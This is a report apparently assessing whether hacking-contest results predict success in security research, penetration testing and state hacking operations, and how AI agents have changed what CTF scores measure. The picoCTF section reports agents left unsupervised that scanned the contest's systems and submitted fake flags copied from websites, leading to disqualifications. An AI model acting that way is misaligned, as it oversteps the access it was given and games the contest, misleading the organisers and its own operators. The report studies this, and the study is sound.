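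Tsai's contest results overlapped with his research, so the research could have helped him in contests as much as the reverse. DEVCORE's *Awards history* records eight top-five places in DEF CON finals between 2014 and 2021. For 2017, it records both second place in the final and first place in an annual list of new web hacking techniques, which Black Hat credits to Tsai. He also shared the DEF CON results with teammates. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, credits another hacker, Lee, with leading HITCON to second place in 2014.

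Amat Cama told ZDNet in *Interview with one of the world's best competitive bug hunters* (2019) that he got his real start in security through CTFs, which he discovered in 2012, and that he began research in 2016. He and Richard Zhu then won three Pwn2Own events in a row in 2018 and 2019. At the second, they won $35,000 and a Tesla Model 3 for exploiting the car's web browser, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (2019). Cama doesn't say how well he did in CTFs, so his career shows that a CTF player can become a leading researcher, but not that a high placing predicts it.

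Ned Williamson's career is a reason not to rely on competition rank. InfoconDB's *Ned Williamson* says that he played for the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, a university team, and worked on Mayhem, the program that won a contest for automated hacking systems. Williamson (2023) says in his Stanford lecture *Testing for Vulnerabilities* that he was on the team in 2014, first worked on Google's Chrome browser in 2017, and moved in 2020 to Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

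In *Attacking Chrome IPC*, Williamson calls himself an "intermediate CTF player", though he may have been comparing himself with exceptionally good teammates. By the time of an earlier talk, he had found more than 30 bugs in Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that should stop a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. About half affected security, and five let an attacker through the barrier. An employer that interviewed only the best players on his team could have missed him.

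Other finalists report similar results. Tong Liu, who reached DEF CON finals with Chinese teams, says in huntr's *Spotlight on Lyutoon* that he has found hundreds of bugs in real software.

### From puzzles to real software

Williamson's contest experience didn't make him productive straight away. He spent six months looking for bugs in Chrome, every evening until 1 a.m. and all day at weekends, before he found one. After that he could find them repeatedly. He thinks success in this work depends more on psychology than on intelligence, and recommends taking on gradually harder projects to build a tolerance for failure.

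He also trained in a way that contests don't require. He would read just enough of a published report on a real flaw to learn which part of the program contained it, then search for the flaw himself before reading the explanation. He first tried this on flaws in a popular reverse engineering tool, and after the first day he thought he would never be able to do it. By the third day, he could spot the flaws once he knew where to look. Williamson still recommends starting with CTF puzzles about compiled programs, because they teach the low-level details and have published solutions.

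Marcus Gaasedelen and his colleague Amy, who came to their security company, RET2 Systems, from the CTF circuit, faced the same change of scale. In *The Layman's Guide to Zero-Day Engineering*, they describe preparing an attack on Apple's Safari browser for Pwn2Own in 2018. They had almost no experience with Apple computers and had to buy one. Safari's engine has about 3 million lines of code, so they narrowed their search to the 350,000 lines that run JavaScript, and then to one folder of about 70,000. They decided to keep searching that folder until they found a flaw.

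They needed a second flaw to get out of Safari's sandbox. They thought bad code takes years to improve, so they chose a component of Apple's operating system in which researchers had reported more than ten suitable flaws in 2016 and four in 2017. The attack worked, but slightly too late to count.

A win at Pwn2Own is therefore much better evidence of skill than a failure is of its absence. In Berlin in 2026, researchers from Palo Alto Networks and Rapid7 also ran out of time. Entrants can even lose before the competition begins. A Swiss master's student writes in *Pwn2Own* (2025) that his university CTF team had a working exploit for a Synology camera, but the manufacturer released an update 12 hours before the event.

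Some good players may never look for bugs in real software. A member of the Indian team bi0s said in huntr's *Spotlight on winters0x64* that he had doubted he could find any, because he had practised mainly on challenges guaranteed to contain bugs. He tried after an older teammate suggested a target. BSides Denver's *Flags to CVEs* (2024), a conference talk summary, claims that most of the world's best researchers started in CTFs, but calls the move to full applications daunting.

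Even if that claim is true, most good players may not become good researchers. Williamson says many of the people he plays with are excellent at exploitation, and he would expect more of them to be prolific bug hunters given how clever they are. This is one player's impression, but he knows both groups well. He thinks the difficulty of finding bugs puts people off, and he gave his talk partly to persuade more players to try.

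### From contests to client work

Champions who became penetration testers or red teamers are harder to find in public sources. One is Olivier Laflamme, who was 24 and carrying out red team exercises for the Royal Bank of Canada when Hack The Box interviewed him for *From college dropout to Senior Red Team Operator* (2023). After dropping out of college, he solved every picoCTF challenge in two months. He then spent thousands of hours on practice labs and contests, and once ranked fourth in the world on Hack The Box.

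Laflamme got his first consulting job after about two and a half years, through people he had met at CTFs. He spent his first two years on ordinary penetration tests before moving to red teaming. He compares penetration testers to Rambo and red teamers to James Bond, and says a red team may need weeks to get a foothold in a well-defended network.

He says no single platform can prepare someone for red teaming in such networks, although Hack The Box teaches the fundamentals. This is more credible because Hack The Box published it even though the company would benefit from the opposite claim. But the interview includes no independent measure of his work. His job is evidence that a bank trusted him with red teaming, but it doesn't establish that he is better at it than colleagues who never competed.

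Stealth is probably the hardest part of the job for a contest player to practise in advance. Compass Security's *I wannabe red team operator* (2025) says red teamers must be quiet and deliberate, and know which of their actions could set off an alarm. Compass staff also won money in Berlin for attacks on two AI coding tools, which shows that one firm can be good at more than one kind of work.

Testers who describe moving to client work mostly mention habits rather than gaps in technical knowledge. A speaker at BSides Bristol (2024) warned that people trained mainly on CTFs may expect to find a serious flaw in every test, and said that agreeing the scope and writing the report often take as long as the testing. In Security Innovation's *Lessons learned as a penetration tester*, a tester wrote that after many CTFs it was easy to dismiss flaws that weren't sensational, such as weak password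 rules. Kolochenko, speaking as an employer, similarly complained that players left simple flaws out of their reports.

*The trinity of Offensive Security archetypes*, by daniiiol, gives a more favourable account. He has done penetration tests, CTFs and bug bounties, and thinks all three use the same technical skills with different priorities. CTFs taught him to stay with one problem until he understood it, and client work taught him to cover a system efficiently. His experience suggests that CTF players can learn the habits they lack.

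### Do professional firms win contests?

If contest skill and professional skill go together, good security firms should also do well in contests. Synacktiv, a French security firm, came first of 551 teams in Hack The Box's annual CTF for companies in May 2025, according to the contest results site CTFtime (2025). It scored 60,175 points, the same as two other teams. Synacktiv had also won in 2024 and come second in 2023.

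Synacktiv and OtterSec both have independent evidence of their quality from Pwn2Own. In Toronto in 2023, Synacktiv took over a Wyze security camera with an attack that required no action from the owner. At the 2026 event in Berlin, three researchers from OtterSec, whose team says the firm wouldn't exist without CTFs, exploited a program for running AI models.

Further down the table, the placings are a poor guide to how good a company is. These are some of them:

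| Team | Place |
|---|---|
| Synacktiv | 1 |
| Microsoft | 8 |
| Tesco | 50 |
| Deloitte Ukraine | 79 |
| Rapid7 | 162 |
| NCC Group Manila | 201 |
| NCC Group UK | 309 |
| Deloitte Cyber Spain | 465 |
| SecureWorks | 552 (last) |

The numbering skips one place, so the last of the 551 teams is numbered 552. Tesco is a supermarket chain, while Rapid7, NCC Group and SecureWorks sell security services. The ranking is not evidence that Tesco would give a client a better penetration test, because firms differ in how many staff they enter and how seriously those staff take the contest. Fluid Attacks, a security firm that finished ninth, says teams could have up to 30 players and that 4,549 people took part in 795 teams, an average of just under six. Its count of teams is higher than CTFtime's, perhaps because it includes teams that never scored. Twenty teams finished on 625 points, presumably because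 they solved the same few easy challenges and stopped.

A firm's overall rating can be even more misleading than its place in one contest. Synacktiv ranked 788th in CTFtime's 2025 rating with results from only two events, where it placed first and third. An employer who looked up a candidate's team on CTFtime could mistake a strong team that rarely competes for a weak one.

Professionals don't always have an advantage over beginners, either. CenturyLink's *Charting the real-world application of CTFs* describes a puzzle from a 2020 contest at DEF CON in which players attacked a fictional gym's website that ran software with a known flaw. One of the company's rookies downloaded a published exploit and used it, while more experienced competitors began with their usual scan of the site, a step that makes more sense in a client's network.

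Professional skill can also carry over to contests. In *Web Pentesters Can't Do CTFs* (kuwguap), a web tester who says he barely touches CTFs reports that he came second in a university competition. Yap (2025) reports in *HTX jointly wins at DEF CON 33 Capture the Flag contest* that staff from a Singapore government agency shared first place in a red-team contest at DEF CON in 2025. But they won as part of a joint team with a university security club, so it is hard to separate the effect of professional experience from that of contest practice.

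### Skill or visibility?

Most of the champions with impressive public careers are vulnerability researchers. This could be because contest tasks overlap most with their work, and Williamson's view that CTF puzzles teach the low-level details supports that explanation. But researchers are also much easier to find, because they get public credit for flaws in famous products, while the best work of penetration testers and red teamers usually stays confidential.

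Conferences add to the imbalance. PentesterLab's *Pentester vs. Security Researcher* (2025) argues that they favor talks on new research, which encourages people to assume, wrongly, that researchers are more skilled than testers. Differences in visibility alone could therefore produce most of the pattern, even if contest skill helped equally in all three jobs.

Many excellent researchers are also missing from lists of contest winners. One of the 2020 Masters of Pwn told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that a lot of people stay out of public view or compete in other ways. Valentina Palmiotti was already a professional researcher when she won at Pwn2Own in March 2024 by exploiting Windows 11. Poremba (2024) notes in *Q&A with Valentina Palmiotti, aka Chompie* that she had never entered before, so earlier lists of Pwn2Own winners would not have included her.

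Google's Project Zero hires people with and without a contest background. Silvanovich and Hawkes (2019), two members of the team, say most recruits have publicly reported flaws in widely used software or worked on related projects. Some came from consultancies, governments or other Google teams, and some came straight from university. Silvanovich says she learned largely by reading about flaws and exploits, and doesn't mention contests. A colleague recommends CTFs as one way to learn.

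A systematic count would be much more informative than individual careers, but none is known for either DEF CON finalists or Pwn2Own winners. It would need to cover everyone in both groups. Suppose that 1,000 people had played in DEF CON finals, 100 had won at Pwn2Own, and 50 had done both. Half of Pwn2Own winners would be former finalists, but only 5% of finalists would have won at Pwn2Own. If the other 50 winners came from 100,000 security professionals who had never reached a final, 0.05% of those professionals would have won, making finalists 100 times as likely to win.

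Researchers could make such a count, but it would take a lot of work. Teams in DEF CON finals are usually large, as SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) notes, and many players use nicknames. Because Pwn2Own is voluntary, researchers should also include serious flaws that finalists reported directly to manufacturers. For penetration testers and red teamers, they would need employers' records, because so little of that work is public.

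## Competitions as a source of recruits for state hacking

State hackers are the hardest group to assess, because governments seldom reveal who they are or how well they work. Outsiders can most easily show that a state sponsors contests, but the state may do so to interest students in computing or to train defenders. Evidence that a state recruits from contests is more useful, because it means officials think the players are worth hiring. The most direct evidence is a named competitor who later took part in an operation. Even if the operation succeeded, it wouldn't show that high scorers make better state hackers than low scorers.

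### China's contest system

China has the best-documented system. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) counted 129 different contests there since 2004, 54 of them annual. The sponsors include the army, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. More than 35,000 people have entered the police ministry's Wangding Cup in a single year. The ten largest contests together attract over 100,000 entries a year, though this counts people each time they enter, and Cary and Benincasa estimated some attendance figures.

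Some of the contests are for hospital IT staff or engineers who protect industrial systems, so sponsorship on this scale doesn't prove that the state wants the players as hackers. In a 2018 notice, the police ministry and the internet regulator encouraged ministries to promote contests, required players to report the flaws they found to the authorities, and repeated that players needed police permission to compete abroad.

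Some Chinese contests include a recruitment process. An MSS bureau and the Ministry of Education founded the Information Security Ironman Triathlon in 2016. The organisers of the first event sent 90 students to a closed training camp for three months, examined them, and recommended some to companies in an industry association. In 2024 the organisers promised to enter every semi-finalist in a "National Cybersecurity Talent Database". Cary and Benincasa found so few mentions of this database that they think the government either keeps it private or never got it working.

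They also report that the police ministry uses the Wangding Cup to find candidates for a talent programme. Part of their evidence comes from privately held documents, so other researchers can't fully check it. They found no formal recruitment at the Qiang Wang Cup, which an army university co-hosts, but think the army is unlikely to pass up the chance to recruit there.

The Zhujian Cup may have tested students in a real operation. About 200 students from 29 universities took part at the end of 2023. They had to complete a political background form that asked about their relatives. They also had to promise not to disrupt the target, and to help delete the data they took and remove any back doors they had installed. Nobody needs such promises on a simulated network, so Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, though they acknowledge that they have no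 conclusive proof. If they are right, the organisers could see whether students were careful on someone else's system and cleaned up afterwards. A recruiter would learn much more about a future operator from that than from a Jeopardy score.

The clearest claim of recruitment for hacking concerns Hainan University. *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, the security company SentinelOne's summary of a conference talk, states that the Chinese state hacking group APT40 used contests there to recruit hackers and obtain software flaws. Cary and Benincasa trace this link to Intrusion Truth, a blog about Chinese state hackers. They add that the *Financial Times* later reported that the Ministry of State Security in Hainan had hired students to translate stolen documents. Translators don't need to be good at hacking, so a student's work for an intelligence agency doesn't necessarily show that contest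 skill was useful.

A state can also benefit from a contest without hiring anyone. At the Tianfu Cup, players attack real products, as at Pwn2Own. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked files attributed to i-SOON, a Chinese security firm, in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for previously unknown flaws that players had found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. However, Lawfare identifies only two cases in which attackers exploited a flaw soon after its disclosure at a contest or conference. The i-SOON chats are evidence that states value what the best players find, but they don't show that those players later worked for the state.

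### Two contest entrants and Salt Typhoon

The best public evidence about named competitors comes from the case of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* says the group broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies and collected calls and texts of US presidential candidates. The United States and 12 other countries issued an advisory naming companies linked to the attacks. Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang co-own one of these companies, and Yu owns half of another.

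The same two names appear among the 2012 winners of the Cisco Network Academy Cup, a student contest linked to the American company's training courses. Both students represented Southwest Petroleum University. Yu's team came second in Sichuan province, while Qiu's came first there and third nationally.

SentinelOne concludes that these are almost certainly the same people. Yu Yang is a common name, but Qiu Daibing is rare. SentinelOne estimates that about 3,194 people in China have that name, which seems to be 100 times too high. The frequencies it gives, 0.27% for the surname and 0.000845% for the given name, imply only about 32 people in a population of 1.4 billion. WIRED's *2 men linked to China’s salt typhoon hacker group* reports that a demographer confirmed the surname figure and thought the full name was unlikely to turn up twice by chance. Both names are even less likely to appear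 together by chance, first at one university and then at one company in the same line of work.

Qiu's LinkedIn profile fits less well, because it names a large networking company as his employer rather than either of the firms in the advisory. SentinelOne suggests that he chose that company because its name resembles that of Yu's other company, which wasn't available on LinkedIn.

The match is limited evidence about hacking contests, because the Cisco contest was about building and running networks, not breaking into them. It may still have helped, since the academy taught students about some of the products that Salt Typhoon later exploited. SentinelOne says the two men carried out the hacking through their firms, but company records show only what they owned, so either of them could have been mainly a manager.

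Two people also can't show whether a high placing predicts success. Researchers noticed Qiu and Yu because of what their companies did, and nobody has reported what became of the two teams that finished above Qiu's in the national final. Cisco's academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China, and SentinelOne stresses that the vast majority don't attack Cisco's products. SentinelOne's more modest lesson is that employers should test practical skill because a degree may be a poor guide. Southwest Petroleum's computer science course had the education ministry's lowest rating, C-, so a recruiter who judged candidates only by their university could have missed both men.

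### Russia's military hackers

The evidence that the Russian state recruits at contests is mostly allegation. In *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), the U.S. Treasury said that Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, hosts large conventions "used as recruiting events for the FSB and GRU", Russia's domestic security service and military intelligence agency. The Treasury gave no examples. According to Vumetric's *Russian infosec firm Positive Technologies trying to stay positive after US sanctions* (2021), the firm called the accusations groundless, and news outlets inferred that the Treasury meant the firm's main event, Positive Hack Days. Even if the Treasury is right, recruiters could meet speakers and job-seekers at a convention without considering contest scores.

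Unit 29155 of the GRU is best known for poisonings and sabotage. Lab52, a threat intelligence team, writes that the unit took up hacking in 2020 with a small group of young officers who were recruited from CTFs and worked with criminals. WIRED's sources had said only that the officers may have come from contests.

The Insider's *Hidden Bear*, an investigation based on leaked emails and server logs, describes very different recruits. It traces the unit's hacking to 2012 and to Tim Stigal, a Chechen blogger who specialised in leaking stolen data under false identities. Stigal brought in a freelance hacker and a man who had been in prison for online crime. The freelancer recruited Yevgeny Bashev, a young hacker with a criminal record, who later ran the server the unit used to target Ukrainian and Western systems.

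Both accounts could be true if Lab52's officers joined a team that Stigal had already started. But the people whose backgrounds The Insider describes came from blogging and crime, and Lab52's young officers are known only as a group. So no named member of the unit is good evidence that contest players succeed in state operations.

The unit's failures are also hard to blame on a lack of technical skill. Militarnyi's *GRU Hacker Unit Exposed After Journalists Access Unsecured Server*, which summarises the investigation, says that most of the unit's operations failed because of low morale and corrupt leadership. The hackers were careless too, leaving server logs unprotected and abandoning email accounts that reporters later searched. A CTF wouldn't have revealed any of these problems, because players don't have to keep their activity secret for years.

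Russia's military also recruits hackers without relying on contests. VSquare describes more than 2,000 leaked documents from a secret department at Bauman Moscow State Technical University that trains students for the GRU. According to DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline*, students moved from classes to supervised placements in military units, and some graduates joined the two GRU units behind the hacking groups APT28 and Sandworm. The GRU can observe these students for years, including in placements close to the real job, so it probably learns little more from their contest results.

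### Singapore, the United States and Britain

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), part of the Ministry of Defence, has held The InfoSecurity Challenge (TISC) since 2020 and publishes unusually clear figures on it. CSIT's *The InfoSecurity Challenge* (2026) says that only citizens can enter and that they compete alone on steadily harder challenges. These rules are useful to a security agency because foreigners might not get clearance and scores don't depend on teammates. The figures below come from CSIT's *TISC 2024 Summary* (2024) and its summaries for 2025 and 2026.

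| Year | Length | Entrants | Solved at least one challenge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16 days | 1,310 | 979 | 75% |
| 2025 | 16 days | 1,325 | 920 | 69% |
| 2026 | 9 days | 1,119 | 1,059 | 95% |

The jump in 2026 doesn't show that entrants had improved, because CSIT changed the format and set different challenges. Solving one challenge is also weak evidence of a player's ability, since 920 people did so in 2025 and nine won cash prizes. The 14 prize winners in 2024 took between nine and 16 days to reach their final levels, and only one reached level 12. A recruiter could learn more about persistence from a contest this long than from a weekend one, but the format also favours people with two free weeks.

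CSIT tells people to enter for cash, badges and merchandise, and doesn't mention jobs. CSIT's *Phantom In The Code* refers more openly to looking for talent, describing a special edition in March 2026 as "designed to uncover the best Singaporean CTF talents". CSIT also trains some of the country's best school players before they represent Singapore abroad, according to NUS Computing's *Singapore’s Next Cyber Defenders Emerge at National Cybersecurity Olympiad 2026* (2026). The agency therefore has good opportunities to spot recruits, but it hasn't published how many it hires or how they perform.

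The Singaporean armed forces use a separate test. Applicants to one scheme must pass a Cyber Selection Test and security vetting before they enlist, according to the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Cyber Specialist (CySpec)*. The published roles are defensive. Teo (2018), in *New Cyber Defence Scheme for NSFs to Be Launched*, explains that the "Cyber Operators" chosen through an earlier version of the scheme monitor and assess threats, so they don't carry out intrusions, despite their title.

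Singapore's government bodies also sponsor contests whose players they mostly can't hire. NCL's *GreyHats CTF & Summit 2025* (2025) lists CSIT and the military's digital service among the sponsors of a university contest that drew 2,674 people to its online qualifiers, with about two-thirds of them entering from abroad.

In the United States, the President's Cup is for people who already work for the federal government. ThreatCluster's *CISA Announces Winners of the 2026 President's Cup Cybersecurity Competition* (2026) reports that over 800 people competed in the 2026 contest, which had separate tracks for attack and defence, and that one winner came from the Navy. The contest can help agencies notice talented staff, but a sailor who wins may owe the result to years of military training. Agencies could compare competitors' scores with their performance at work, although such a study would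 cover only people who had already been hired. Britain's government sponsors the UK Cyber Team, but SANS's account of the programme does not give the number of players who joined an intelligence agency.

### Who does what in a state operation

A state hacking operation needs several kinds of worker, and competitions are a much better source of some kinds than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the tasks each kind of worker does.

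| Role | Main work | Fit with contest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit developer | Finds flaws in software and turns them into reliable attacks | Good, especially for hard exploitation puzzles |
| Operator | Gets into the target's network, explores it and stays hidden | Partial, since contests rarely test stealth |
| Infrastructure staff | Run the servers and hijacked devices that disguise where an attack comes from | Weak, since the work is closer to system administration |
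| Analyst or translator | Chooses targets and makes sense of stolen material | Very weak |

The people who find flaws and the people who use them may not work for the same organisation. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, describes a Chinese system in which top civilian hackers find flaws, security agencies get exclusive access to them, and private contractors carry out the espionage. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes a group that the MSS oversees and that uses contractors and front companies. American and Chinese agencies also buy exploits through supply chains in which middlemen add a markup (DeSombre Bernsen, Sherman and Patja, 2025). An operator can therefore use an excellent exploit without being able to write one.

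Exploit development is the role most strongly linked to contest success. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Programs, Hacking Contests Power China's Cyber Offense*, citing Benincasa, reports that one Chinese team won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2014, and that seven won 79% in 2017. China banned its hackers from Western contests in 2018. In *From World Champions to State Assets* (War on the Rocks), Benincasa found that a small group of researchers accounted for much of China's reporting of flaws to Apple, Google and Microsoft, and that they worked for the companies that supply the most flaws to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

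Pwn2Own closely resembles a vulnerability researcher's job, so the finding may not apply to ordinary CTFs. It also concerns researchers whose employers pass flaws to the state, and is not evidence that they would be good at hiding in a foreign network for months.

Contest builders may sometimes be more useful to a state than contest players. Beijing Integrity Tech provides the simulated networks for at least 26 of the recurring Chinese contests that Cary and Benincasa studied. In September 2024, American agencies accused the company of hijacking hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices for use in attacks. Cary and Benincasa think its experience of running simulated networks probably helped, though they say it is unclear how much. Setting up and maintaining a large network is useful practice for infrastructure work, but contest players don't get that practice because the organisers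 do the work for them.

### Why states might recruit at contests anyway

Agencies may recruit from contests because they believe the scores predict professional skill. Some may have good evidence for this, since they know their recruits' contest results and later job performance, but they haven't published any such evidence.

A contest can also be worth running just to meet candidates, even if the order in which they finish predicts nothing. CSIT's prize fund in 2025 was S$30,000, or about S$23 per entrant. Building the challenges costs more, but a recruiter still gets a list of over a thousand interested citizens for roughly what an agency would charge to fill one or two jobs.

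Some approaches to players seem to have little to do with their scores. Cary and Benincasa write about Matt, an American student who played in RealWorldCTF in China. After the first day of the competition, before anyone knew the final result, two women from the event paid for his group's dinner and asked for his contact details. At least one of them was on the event's staff. Cary and Benincasa treat this as an approach by Chinese intelligence, although the women didn't ask him to do anything.

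Chinese ministries may also want the prestige of a famous contest, whether or not it produces better hackers. Many Chinese contest websites present their events as part of Xi Jinping's plan to make China a "cyber powerhouse", and several ministries run their own national contests. Cary and Benincasa think it wasteful for one country to have so many.

Contests are now so common that many state hackers would be former players even if agencies ignored the results. In a 2023 Chinese white paper, 75% of colleges said they gave financial rewards to students who did well in contests, which gives students a reason to enter. If 60% of a country's security graduates have competed and an agency hires among them at random, about 60% of its recruits will be former players. A higher share would suggest that the agency favors former players or that they are more likely to want to work there, but it wouldn't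 show that former players do better work.

State hackers also did without competitions for a long time. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, CTFs became more common in China only in the early 2010s. Before that, members of the country's "red hacker" groups learned by attacking and defending real systems. This gave them direct practice at the job, but a government that trained people this way today would risk exposing its operations.

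Agencies that hire players seem to treat a good score as a reason to assess them further. The first Ironman Triathlon players faced three months of training and another exam before the organisers recommended anyone. The Zhujian Cup required a political check, and Singapore's armed forces add security vetting to their own test. An agency that selects in stages can benefit from a contest that predicts performance only modestly, because it can reject unsuitable players later, but it will still miss good operators who never entered or who scored badly.

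Recruiting from public contests has another drawback for a secret service, because the organizers may publish the winners' names. SentinelOne connected Qiu and Yu to their student days through a list of winners published by their university. CSIT lists the full names of TISC's prize winners on its website, where a foreign intelligence agency can also read them.

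## What a competition score measures when players use AI

Most of the evidence on contest players comes from before AI could solve the puzzles for them. The CSAW survey dates from 2016, Orange Tsai's second-place finishes at DEF CON from 2014 and 2017, and the last round of GAMBiT from March 2025. A score earned in 2026 may measure, and therefore predict, something different.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) shows how quickly this happened at BSidesSF, a Jeopardy-style contest in San Francisco. An employee of the security firm played alone in 2025 and came fifth. In 2026, the same player estimated that they would have finished about 75th without AI. Sixteen teams solved every puzzle that year, whereas only the winning team had come close in 2025. The player didn't think the puzzles had become much easier.

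The player used a $100-a-month AI agent, a program in which a language model plans steps, runs tools and reacts to the results. The player started a copy for each puzzle with the instruction "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress", and occasionally steered it in a better direction. This solved almost every puzzle but did not get the player into the top ten. The top ten teams had software that watched for new puzzles, ran several agents on each one and submitted the flags automatically. Because speed decided ties, a team could gain places by paying for more agents.

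A score now depends on the player's hacking skill, the model, the money spent running it and the player's skill in directing it. How much each factor matters varies between players and between contests. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried puzzles from Austria's national contest. Ten per cent used autonomous agents, while 31% said they had no experience of using AI in their work. In April 2026, Include Security reported that AI still couldn't solve most puzzles by itself at the hardest events, such as DEF CON, so human skill counted for more there.

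### Six years of picoCTF records

Carnegie Mellon has the best long-run data, because it has kept records of picoCTF players since 2021. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, compared the strongest teams in each year's contest:

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
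| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every puzzle, so only their finishing times separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in less than eight hours. Weaker teams also improved, and the solve rate for hard puzzles across all teams rose from between 5% and 7% in earlier years to over 18%.

The logs don't record whether a player used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer it mainly from timing. The median time before any team solved a hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. They say the puzzles were as difficult as before, and they doubt that answers leaked, because a leak usually causes a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solutions came immediately and from the top teams.

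Their argument against a third explanation, that stronger people entered, is less convincing. They point out that newcomers did much better than in the past, while returning players became less likely to climb the rankings. Of those who returned before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But a wave of talented newcomers would also push returning players down and produce the same pattern. AI is still the likelier cause, since talent alone is unlikely to have cut the time so much in one year. The percentiles can't show whether returning players learned less, because a player who improves can still drop in percentile if others improve faster.

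Some players let agents compete without checking their work. In the logs, the organisers found automated scans of the contest's systems and many wrong answers, and they disqualified some of the players responsible. Several protested that they hadn't meant to cheat. Their agents had found fake flags on websites that claimed to have the answers, and had submitted them. The organisers could spot this because the flags were wrong, but when an agent submitted a correct flag, they couldn't reliably tell whether the player understood the solution.

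### AI-assisted teams against human teams

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave teams with and without AI the same 36 puzzles in an event called NeuroGrid. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one puzzle. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, and 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of each group. However, the best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

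The figure of 3.2 averages the ratios for individual puzzles, which gives a lot of weight to puzzles that few teams solved. For example, if 6% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human teams solve one puzzle, and 60% and 50% solve another, the ratios are 6 and 1.2. Their average is 3.6, but the AI-assisted teams' overall solve rate is only 1.3 times as high. Hack The Box also reports that, among teams that solved anything, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the puzzles and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7.

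Teams chose which side to enter, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. People who can set up an agent may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, and more than half of the active human teams solved nothing. The sides weren't matched in other ways either. In diemoeve's *Neurogrid CTF*, a player describes competing alone and finishing in the top four of the human event. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, reports coming fifth on the AI side without solving any puzzle by hand, so his placing is mostly evidence about his software. He started the agents, watched them and prompted them to try something new when they stopped.

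The human win at the top is weak evidence that the best people are still ahead. There were eight times as many human teams, so if the two sides were equally good, the best team would be human about 89% of the time. The top 5% of the AI side was also only six teams. The largest possible ratio shrinks as human teams get better, because if they solve 60% of the puzzles, nobody can solve more than 1.67 times as many. Models have also improved since then. Kabir, the former top-ten player, wrote in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 could solve some of Hack The Box's hardest exploitation puzzles from a single prompt.

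### Strong teams and lifted teams

AI could make a ranking less informative by helping weaker players catch up, or widen the gap if the best players use it most, and there are signs of both.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) covers the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the annual contest for companies that Synacktiv won in 2025. Agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, up from three the year before. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the teams' success, since strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. The agents' accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, but that probably understates AI's contribution, because points would count as human if a player got the answer from a chatbot and submitted it personally.

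Satoki Tsuji, who runs the Japanese security firm Ikotas Labs, described the opposite effect in a conference talk reported by the technology site @IT (2026). A South Korean team won the qualifying round of Codegate, an international contest, by running many AI agents in parallel, and Tsuji's own team used AI to come second. He thought teams like these would have finished around 20th without AI. The Korean team said it had given the agents no special expertise. Tsuji's team runs 100 to 200 agents at once, and he considers $2,000 a month too little to spend.

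His estimate of 20th place is a guess, but it fits the BSidesSF player's expected drop from 5th to 75th without AI. Debono argues that Jeopardy rankings increasingly measure how much AI a team can afford. Kabir says that many well-known teams have stopped playing or now enter with far fewer people, so tenth place in 2026 may mean beating weaker human players than it did in 2023.

### The effect on prediction

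If AI gave every player the same boost, scores would predict job performance as well as before. They predict it less well when teams tie, as the top 50 did in picoCTF, or when some players rank higher for reasons that don't matter at work. The clearest example is being able to spend more on AI, because an employer chooses and pays for the AI its staff use.

Suppose that scores correlated at 0.25 with job performance before AI, in the middle of the range that research on other hiring tests suggests. Suppose also that skill in directing AI correlates at 0.30 with performance, and that AI spending doesn't correlate with it at all. If these influences are unrelated to one another and each affects scores equally, the correlations would be:

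| What scores depend on | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Hacking skill alone | 0.25 |
| Hacking skill and AI spending | 0.18 |
| Hacking skill and skill in directing AI | 0.39 |
| All three | 0.32 |

The second figure is 0.25 divided by the square root of 2, because spending doubles the variance of the scores without adding anything that helps predict performance. The third is the sum of 0.25 and 0.30, divided by the square root of 2. AI could therefore make scores better or worse at predicting performance. The 0.30 is invented for the example, and no study has measured it.

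The optimistic case is strongest for vulnerability research. Tsuji built software that gives a model a program's source code, has it look for dangerous sections, and then tests them automatically. @IT reports that junior engineers used it to find previously unknown flaws in Firefox and in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. An employer might well want people who can build such a system. But Tsuji may deserve most of the credit for those finds, and a contest score can likewise reflect the work of whoever built the player's tools. Kabir says much of the software for running agents in CTFs is free to download, so using it shows little skill, even at working with AI.

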